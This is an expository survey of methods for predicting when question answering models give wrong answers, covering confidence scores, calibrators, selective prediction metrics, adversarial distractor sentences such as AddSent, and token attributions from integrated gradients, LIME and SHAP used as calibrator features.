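# Explanation and attribution features for predicting when question answering models are wrong

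## Confidence scores, calibrators and attributions

A question answering model takes a question, often with a passage of text, and returns an answer. Wrong answers usually have the same form and fluency as right ones, so researchers pair the model, called the base model, with a smaller one, called a calibrator, that predicts whether each answer is correct. The system can then withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, which is known as selective prediction.

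The simplest calibrators use the probabilities the base model assigns to its answers. Others also receive information about how the base model reached an answer, such as the words the answer depended on, the model's attention weights, or an explanation the model wrote.

### Extractive and generated answers

In extractive question answering, the answer is always a span, meaning a stretch of the given passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. One question is what causes precipitation to fall. The paragraph includes the phrase "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". The model gets no list of choices, so any span could be the answer, and a 100-word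 passage has 5,050 spans.

Exact match and F1 both compare a predicted span with the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Exact match gives credit only if the prediction is identical to a reference, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough", the prediction has four words after the article is removed. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best-matching one counts.

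Current language models generate an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time instead of selecting it. They work either from memory alone (closed-book) or with a passage in the prompt (with-context). Exact match suits such answers poorly because a model can phrase a right answer in many ways, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, had a judge model compare each answer with the reference under three differently worded prompts, and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. A human who relabelled 100 of these without seeing the verdicts agreed with the judge on 98. Errors in these labels carry over to any calibrator trained on them.

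### Probability as confidence

A base model first gives every candidate answer a raw score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of candidate $k$, and the sum runs over all candidates. The most direct measure of confidence, MaxProb, is the probability of the answer the model gives, which is the highest of any candidate. It requires no calibrator.

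The softmax only compares candidates with one another and doesn't measure how much the question resembles the training data, so a candidate can get a high probability merely because the alternatives scored lower. The exponential also magnifies gaps between scores. Three candidates with scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.79, and doubling the scores raises it to 0.96. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average top probability of 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise.

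A mathematical result lies behind this. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise linear unit. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving away from the origin in almost any direction eventually leads into a region that never ends. From there on, the scores grow in proportion to the distance, the gaps between them grow too, and the top probability approaches 1. The proof needs inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly even to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Text models depart further from its assumptions, so for question answering the result is better read as an illustration of overconfidence than as a guarantee of it.

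Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that the top probability was useful for ranking predictions, even though it was misleading on its own. Misclassified digits had an average top probability of 86%, which is far too high, but correctly classified digits tended to have higher values still. MaxProb has been a baseline ever since, and *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) still treats it as the state of the art on multiple-choice questions.

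For generated answers, which probability to use is less obvious, because the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and varied only the context in which they read its token probability, across five open models and four datasets. They compared this probability with the confidence the model stated in words. Changing the context shifted the gap between the two by about its own size, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset it reversed which score was better. A claim that some feature "adds to the probability" therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured that probability.

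### Calibrators and calibration

A calibrator is a binary classifier trained on the base model's past answers, each labeled correct or incorrect. It outputs a score for how likely a new answer is to be correct. The base model does not change.

The name "calibrator" can be confused with calibration in the older statistical sense, which requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 of which should be correct. They measured miscalibration using the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions with similar confidence into bins, then averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. By this measure, an image classifier from 1998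 was well calibrated, while a much deeper and more accurate network was clearly overconfident.

Confidence scores can match the frequency of correct answers without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 70% of questions, a score of 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Conversely, halving every score of a good calibrator ruins the match with frequencies but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, use "calibration" to mean classifying answers as right or wrong, as does most of the work on explanation features. The measures in the next few paragraphs depend only on the order of the answers.

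### Coverage-F1 area and AUROC

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining. If it answers only its most confident questions, coverage is low and the average quality should be high. A coverage-F1 curve shows how the average F1 changes as the system answers more. Here are five invented answers, with two competing confidence scores for each:

| Answer | MaxProb | Calibrator score | F1 |
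|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0 |

MaxProb puts the answers in the order A, B, C, D, E. At 20% coverage the system gives only answer A, and the average F1 is 1.0. At 40% it adds B, which is wrong, and the average drops to 0.5. The calibrator's order is A, C, D, B, E, which delays the damage:

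| Coverage | Average F1, MaxProb order | Average F1, calibrator order |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The coverage-F1 area is the average F1 over all coverage levels. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, it is 65.8 for MaxProb and 79.2 for the calibrator. No ordering of these five answers gives a larger area than the calibrator's. Both curves end at the same point because F1 at full coverage depends only on the quality of the base model's answers. The area therefore allows fair comparisons only between confidence scores for the same answers.

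Some papers plot the error rate instead of F1, which gives a risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area under the curve is better. Others report the highest coverage at which the system reaches a fixed accuracy. If only exact matches count as correct in the example, A and C are correct. The system can then answer 20% of the questions with at least 80% accuracy when they are ranked by MaxProb, and 40% when they are ranked by the calibrator.

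AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The two correct and three wrong answers in the example form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. MaxProb ranks every pair correctly except B and C, for an AUROC of 0.83, while the calibrator ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0.

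### The Kamath calibrator

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) introduced the calibrator that later work tried to outperform. Its seven features are the five highest answer probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the predicted answer. The calibrator is a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes.

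Kamath and colleagues simulated a system whose users ask a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained their base model, BERT-base (a language model from 2018), on SQuAD. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a second dataset. They then tested on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a third dataset, which was out-of-domain for both the base model and the calibrator. The second and third datasets came from a pool of five (NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions), and the results are averages over all 20 ways to choose one for the calibrator and another for the test.

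| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, base model also trained on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible order of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The gain over MaxProb is about eight percentage points at 80% accuracy, which leaves considerable room for improvement. A more compute-intensive variant reached 60.0% by running the base model 30 times with random parts switched off (dropout) and using the averaged probabilities. This variant needs access to the model's internals. Ye and Durrett omitted the dropout features when they adopted the calibrator as a baseline, and "Kamath calibrator" below refers to the version without them.

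MaxProb did worse because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar datasets and, if anything, underconfident on SQuAD. At a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of answers to out-of-domain questions, but a mixed test ranks both kinds of answer equally. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone, or on out-of-domain questions alone, the calibrator's advantage nearly vanished. Much of what it had learned was therefore to correct for the source of the question.

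The feature tests also show that most of the signal comes from the probabilities, since coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6% without any of them. Removing passage length, which according to Kamath et al. differs greatly between domains, lowered coverage by more than four points. The Kamath calibrator therefore uses more than the probabilities, and a new feature that only helped to identify a question's source might add little to it. Kamath et al. also tried question length and word overlap between question and passage, but neither improved the calibrator on validation data.

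Some of the calibrator's remaining errors were grading errors. Kamath and colleagues trained it with NewsQA as the extra dataset, then inspected 100 of its most confident mistakes on TriviaQA. In 62% of them, the base model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span that should have counted as correct.

### A wider comparison with MaxProb

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, examined whether such gains were typical by testing several methods on 17 datasets. The datasets covered question answering, duplicate detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The methods included averaging over dropout runs, changing the training labels to discourage extreme probabilities, and several calibrators, one of them close to Kamath's. No method beat MaxProb consistently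 and by a considerable margin across familiar, out-of-domain and adversarial data. On adversarial data, which researchers construct to mislead a model, most methods did slightly worse than MaxProb.

The question answering figures are milder than that summary suggests. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 6.15 for the Kamath-style calibrator and 6.71 for MaxProb on SQuAD, and 45.93 against 46.73 on out-of-domain datasets. The calibrator also did better on adversarial questions (33.27 against 33.69), but that result is hard to interpret because the paper names adversarial datasets only for the other two tasks. Giving a calibrator more information about the input did not by itself improve it, since a BERT calibrator that read the entire input text did far worse than MaxProb in all three settings (60.31 on out-of-domain datasets, for instance).

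The two papers disagree less than it may seem, because their setups differed. Varshney and colleagues trained every calibrator on in-domain data only and scored familiar and unfamiliar datasets separately. Kamath and colleagues had found their largest gains when they added an extra dataset to training and tested on a mixture of datasets.

Both studies used BERT-base, which is tiny beside current language models, but the difficulty with unfamiliar data remains. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that separate assessor models and classifiers on a language model's internal states can improve confidence estimates in-domain, but not consistently on code and factual questions from outside the training domain.

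### Attributions, attention weights and hidden states

The features that might improve on this baseline come from three places in the base model's computation.

An attribution is a number for each input token that says how much the token contributed to the answer. The simplest way to compute one is to hide the token and run the model again. If hiding the year in a question cuts the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the year has a large attribution. Ye and Durrett used LIME and SHAP, two methods that hide many combinations of tokens and fit a simple linear model to the results. These methods need only the base model's outputs, so they also work on models available only through an API, but they are slow because each explanation takes many runs.

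Current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights, which come from inside the model, are the proportions of that mixture. Each layer has several sets of weights, called heads, and each token's weights within a head add up to 1. One can use them to compute what share of an answer token's attention falls on the passage, or whether it is concentrated on a few words or spread over many. A large weight shows that information moved between two positions at one step, but not that the final answer depended on that information. An attribution tries to estimate that dependence.

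A hidden state is the list of numbers, often thousands, that a model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention step and a further processing step to the previous state, and the last state determines the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the state of a model that had read a question but not started its answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and after training on trivia questions they also worked on other knowledge datasets. Individual numbers in a hidden state have no evident meaning, so a successful probe does little to explain why an answer is wrong. Attributions are easier to interpret because they belong to particular words.

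The case for using attributions is that MaxProb cannot distinguish between two answers with a probability of 0.9, even though one may depend on the name that the question asks about and the other on a few common words that happen to recur in an irrelevant sentence. Ye and Durrett give an example of two questions from SQuAD-Adv, a set of SQuAD questions with a misleading sentence added to each passage. The base model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly, and the attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage distinguished the two cases. The hypothesis is that such differences are regular enough for a calibrator to learn, and that they help to reveal which of two equally probable answers is wrong.

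## Early uses of attributions to find question answering errors

Jia and Liang (2017) wrote the misleading sentences in SQuAD-Adv for *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, to test whether models with high SQuAD scores understood the passages or only matched words. The sentences resembled answers to the questions but did not answer them. This experiment did not involve attributions, but other researchers then used attributions to explain why such sentences mislead a model on some questions but not on others, and later to predict when they would.

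### The AddSent procedure

Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
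2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one from a fixed list covering 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

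AddSent then runs the model with each remaining version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust model reached only 46.6. Human F1 fell far less, from 92.6 to 89.2 when Jia and Liang added one randomly chosen approved sentence, and to 79.5 under AddSent. The drop was larger under AddSent partly because it takes the worst result from up to five versions, and people sometimes make mistakes anyway.

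Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely. When one of these switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Because nearly all the new errors had the same cause, SQuAD-Adv is an unusually favorable test for any feature that shows where an answer came from.

Some questions survived the attack, and two properties of the text helped to explain which. The figures below are for an ensemble of BiDAF models, a pre-transformer design, and cover only questions that it had answered correctly before the attack:

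| Property of the question | Answer stayed correct | Answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares an exact four-word sequence with the original passage | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| Has eight words or fewer | 32.7% | 11.8% |

An exact match gives the model a strong cue to the right part of the passage. Short questions are safer because AddSent always changes at least one word, and a single change to a short question can make the added sentence irrelevant. In a long question, many other words still match the added sentence.

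A program can compute both properties without running the model, so attributions are worth computing only if they add information that such simple counts lack. Question length and word overlap did not help the Kamath calibrator on ordinary datasets, but overlap should matter more on AddSent passages, where the attack depends on it.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training a BiDAF model on AddSent-style passages, which raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, F1 dropped to 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and reject the usual fake answers. A calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv could learn similar shortcuts, so a good result on that dataset may not carry over to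 other misleading passages.

### Integrated gradients

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used attributions to find errors in question answering models. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. It can miss an important input if the output has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

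Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the model's answer, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which require access to the model's weights.

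The attributions depend on the baseline. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question with the unchanged passage as their baseline, so their attributions divide the question's effect among its words and assign none to the passage.

Attributions also depend on the choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line, which integrated gradients use, always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles when their values and baselines are equal. But suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average over the orders in which the inputs could be added and split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results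 "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that the proofs singling out integrated gradients all fix the type of method and the path in advance.

Attributions are also hard to check. If an important word gets a low attribution, the model may have made little use of it, or the attribution may be wrong. One way to find out is to use the attribution to predict how changing the word will affect the model's answer, then change the word and see.

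### Using attributions to explain and improve attacks

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to find errors in models that answer questions about images, tables and passages. One image model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. Few words in the question had a high attribution, and replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" did not change the answer.

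They then put phrases that added no content in front of every question. The phrase "in not many words", made of words that tended to have high attributions, lowered the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. "Answer this for me", whose words had low attributions, lowered it only to 49.8%. The difference is good evidence that the attributions had identified words that influenced the model. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, ran a similar attack using questions that blind people had asked about their photographs. Two phrases together reduced one model's accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, although Halbe had computed the attributions on a different model. With empty questions, the attacked model's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 35.4%.

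The table model sometimes answered correctly for a bad reason. To find the nation with the most gold medals, it selected the first row, which worked only because the table was already sorted. The word "gold" had a high attribution for this choice. The model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on altered versions of the tables. Attributions can therefore reveal that a correct answer is fragile, but a calibrator that treated every such case as an error would reject some correct answers.

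For passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 100 AddSent examples with a model that was then state of the art on SQuAD. They found two conditions under which the added sentence changed the answer:

- **A content word in the question had little or no attribution, and the added sentence changed that word.** One question asked whose place Kubiak took after a certain Super Bowl. "Super" had a low attribution, and a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" misled the model.
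- **A content word in the question did not occur in the passage.** One question asked about the hotel where the Panthers stayed, but the passage did not contain the word "hotel". A sentence about the Vikings staying at "Chicago hotel" changed the answer.

The attack failed when the added sentence lacked a content word with a high attribution. For a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, "Australia" had a high attribution, and adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had no effect. Putting "Australia" back into the sentence made the attack work. For a question about the Count of Melfi, adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed, but the same sentence with "Melfi" in place of "Bracco" succeeded.

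The paper lists five failed attacks that succeeded after editing, but three of the edits also moved the sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning, so they don't isolate the effect of the new wording. One of these edits changed "2.5 billion" to "1.5 billion" for a question about 2.5 million years ago, which removed a matching word instead of keeping one. The paper doesn't report how many other edits failed, so the examples show that the technique can work but not how often.

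The sample of 100 has similar limits. Examining examples by hand is a good way to discover a pattern, but the paper does not report how many examples fit it. Most questions contain several content words, so someone who already knows that the attack worked can often find one with a low attribution. Even with counts, a proportion near one half in a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

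Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on 1,000 pairs of questions and added sentences, of which 508 misled the model. When the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, 63% of attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The pattern held, but it was much weaker than the hand-picked examples suggest.

The percentages imply groups of roughly 400 and 600 cases. Predicting failure for the smaller group and success for the larger one would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Some of this advantage may come from word overlap, because a sentence that lacks an important question word also tends to share fewer words with the question. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to compare sentences that lacked high-attribution words with sentences that lacked other nouns and adjectives.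 They also did not test whether the model's probability predicted the outcome equally well.

### Explanations as features for combining models

Rajani and Mooney had already fed explanations into a trained classifier, though for a different purpose. In *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering* (2018), they combined three models that answered questions about images. Their classifier, called a stacker, predicted whether each answer the models proposed was correct, and the system returned the answer with the highest score.

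The stacker's basic inputs were the three models' confidence scores. Rajani and Mooney added the type of question, the words in the question, features of the image and features based on explanations. To get the explanation features, they used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map of the image regions that contributed to an answer. They ranked the pixels in each map by importance and calculated how closely the rankings from each pair of models agreed, which gave three numbers. They reasoned that agreement on an answer is more trustworthy if the models also relied on the same part of the image.

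| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 62.56% |
| Stacker with confidence scores only | 63.12% |
| Adding question and answer types | 65.25% |
| Adding question words | 65.50% |
| Adding image features | 65.54% |
| Adding explanation features | 67.26% |

The explanation features appear to add 1.72 percentage points. But when Rajani and Mooney removed one group of features at a time, on a smaller test set, removing the explanation features lowered performance the least. They concluded that these were the least informative of the four groups.

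Their 2017 workshop paper, *Using Explanations to Improve Ensembling of Visual Question Answering Systems*, reported an accuracy gain of only 0.10 points, from 65.44% to 65.54%. The two figures came from different test sets, so the comparison was not exact. The 2017 paper gives 65.54% as the accuracy with explanation features, but the 2018 paper gives it as the accuracy without them, and the scores for each type of answer also match between the two papers. The 2018 paper does not explain the change in description, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

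Although the stacker predicted correctness, Rajani and Mooney used it only to choose between answers. The competition penalized unanswered questions, so their system always answered, even when the stacker classified every option as wrong. They reported the accuracy of the chosen answers but not how well the stacker's scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Their features also required several models, whereas a calibrator usually evaluates the answers of just one.

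### Predicting behavior with hand-written rules

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) compared seven attribution methods by how well they predicted the behavior of a text question answering model. They ran a RoBERTa model (an improved version of BERT) on a question and its passage, then on several altered versions of the passage, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then tried to predict whether it would change using only the attributions for the original passage.

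In one example, the question is whether two films are both documentaries. The model correctly answered yes, and integrated gradients gave high attributions to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the passage, which suggested that the model had compared the films. But replacing one or both words with "romance" did not change the answer, so the model's reasoning was worse than the attributions made it look.

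Ye and colleagues wrote a rule for each of three kinds of test. Each rule turns the attributions into a prediction by reducing them to a single number and comparing that number with a threshold.

The researchers took 50 yes/no comparison questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that often require combining several facts, and swapped the properties being compared, such as two people's nationalities. The rule adds up the attributions of the property words. If the total is high, it predicts that the answer will change at least once.

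Another 50 HotpotQA questions take two steps because answering them requires an intermediate fact. One asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The researchers added sentences that answered only the main part of the question, such as one about the fight song of the University of Texas. The rule predicts that the model will be misled if a high share of the question's total attribution falls on the main part.

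For 276 SQuAD questions, each with more than three valid AddSent sentences, the rule predicts that no attack will change the answer if the proper nouns and numbers in the question have high attributions.

Four of the methods score individual tokens: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DiffMask. DiffMask learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer. The other three methods score pairs of tokens, which may suit question answering better because the model has to match words in the question with words in the passage. Archipelago measures the joint effect of tokens while hiding most of the others. Attention attribution applies the integrated gradients formula to attention weights, increasing them from zero to their actual values.

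Ye and colleagues also introduced a layer-wise version of attention attribution. The original method scales the weights in all layers at once, but weights in higher layers depend on what happens in lower ones, so this can distort the gradients. The new version changes one layer at a time:

$$\mathrm{ATTR}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/l}(D, \alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha$$

$A_l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, and $D$ is the question and passage. $F_{/l}$ is the model's output when only that layer's weights change, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Adding the results over all heads and layers gives a score for each pair of tokens.

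The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the model's behavior, in percent:

| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no comparisons | Two-step questions | AddSent passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
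| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Layer-wise attention attribution was the most accurate method in all three tests. It beat the best token-level method by 12 points on the yes/no comparisons, but that was only six more correct predictions out of 50. On the two-step questions, it led by just one prediction.

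The AddSent results are more reliable because they cover more questions. On AddSent, the layer-wise method was about 12 points more accurate than the model's confidence and about two points more accurate than LIME, which doesn't need access to the model's weights. Integrated gradients, which the earlier AddSent analysis used, was only about three points more accurate than confidence. Ye and colleagues mention that integrated gradients may work less well for text because the points between the baseline and a real word do not correspond to any word.

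All of these accuracies are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same questions they used for testing. In the yes/no comparisons, for example, the model's confidence reached 64% accuracy even though its area under the curve, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.50, no better than guessing. On AddSent passages, the area under the curve was 0.58 for confidence, 0.68 for LIME and 0.72 for the layer-wise method, so the advantage of attributions there does not depend on the choice of threshold.

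None of the methods could explain why changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer. The model had probably learned where answers tend to appear, and attributions to words do not reveal a preference for a position.

Ye and colleagues predicted whether an answer would change, which differs from whether it was correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a passage. They compared attributions with confidence using only fixed rules, and noted that they had too few examples to train a predictor. None of these early studies trained a classifier on attributions to identify a single model's wrong answers and compared it with one based on probabilities. Ye and Durrett did so later in 2021, and their classifier outperformed both MaxProb and the Kamath calibrator on SQuAD-Adv.

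## How LIME and SHAP attributions become calibrator features

Ye and Durrett designed their calibrator for people who want to use a question answering model in a new domain but can't retrain it or see its weights. The base model was a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, and the calibrator learned from 500 labeled answers in the new domain. For each answer, they computed one attribution per token, summed the attributions within groups of similar tokens, and gave the totals and the answer probabilities to a random forest.

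### Computing one attribution per token

The attributions came from two methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. As Ye and Durrett use them, both follow the same steps:

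1. Run the base model on the full question and passage, and record its answer.
2. Choose a random subset of the tokens and replace each one with a mask token, a placeholder that RoBERTa learned to handle in training.
3. Run the base model on the masked text and record the probability of the original answer, even if the model now prefers another one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Ye and Durrett used 2,048 masked versions of each question and passage.
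5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which tokens were visible. The coefficient of each token is its attribution.

The last step minimizes a weighted squared error:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the full input of $n$ tokens. The vector $z$ describes one masked version, with $z_i = 1$ if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $h_x(z)$ is the masked text. The function $f$ gives the base model's probability for the original answer, $g$ is the linear model, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of token $i$. The kernel $\pi_x(z)$ weights each masked version in the fit, and $\Omega$ penalizes large coefficients.

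Ribeiro and colleagues limited each LIME explanation to a small number of words so that people could read it, but a calibrator can use a coefficient for every token. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software removes all occurrences of a chosen word at once. In question answering, this would give a name one attribution shared between the question and the passage. Ye and Durrett gave each position its own attribution, which lets the calibrator treat the question and the passage separately.

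Hiding one token at a time would take less computation than SHAP, but it gives misleading totals when the answer's probability depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 if a name is visible in both the question and the passage, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either occurrence removes the full 0.8, so the two attributions add up to 1.6, twice the change from hiding both. SHAP gives each occurrence 0.4, which adds up to the correct total of 0.8.

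A linear fit that weights all four combinations equally also gives each occurrence 0.4, but its constant term is −0.2, so it predicts 0.6 for the full text instead of 0.8. No linear model can fit all four combinations exactly, because the effect of one occurrence depends on whether the other is visible. Question answering depends heavily on this kind of matching, so an attribution for a single token is always a simplification.

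### How LIME and SHAP weight the masked inputs

LIME and SHAP differ in the kernel. Ye and Durrett give LIME's as

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{\cos}(x, h_x(z))}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between the masked and the full input, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. In the standard software, the distance is $1 - \sqrt{|z|/n}$, where $|z|$ is the number of visible tokens. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight therefore depends only on how many tokens are hidden. Hiding the name that a question asks about has the same effect on the weight as hiding a comma.

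Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose the exact kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues square the distance, as does the standard software, but Ye and Durrett's formula does not, and they don't give a value for the kernel width $\sigma$. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, changing the width from a narrow value to the default changed the attribution of the word "came" from negative to positive. They knew of no principled way to choose the width.

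SHAP uses

$$\pi_x(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee derived this kernel from three requirements:

- The attributions and the constant term add up to the model's output for the full input.
- A feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution does not fall.

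Only Shapley values meet all three, and this kernel makes the linear fit produce them. The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and the completely masked input, so the linear model must match the base model exactly on both. The proof also requires the penalty $\Omega$ to be zero. Ye and Durrett describe an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared coefficients) for both methods, and with it the fit only approximates Shapley values.

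The two kernels treat heavily masked inputs very differently. For an input of eight tokens, the weights are as follows, using the standard software's settings for LIME:

| Visible tokens | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.97 | 0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.04 | 0.125 |

LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the original. SHAP gives an input with one visible token as much weight as an input with one hidden token, because both isolate the effect of a single token.

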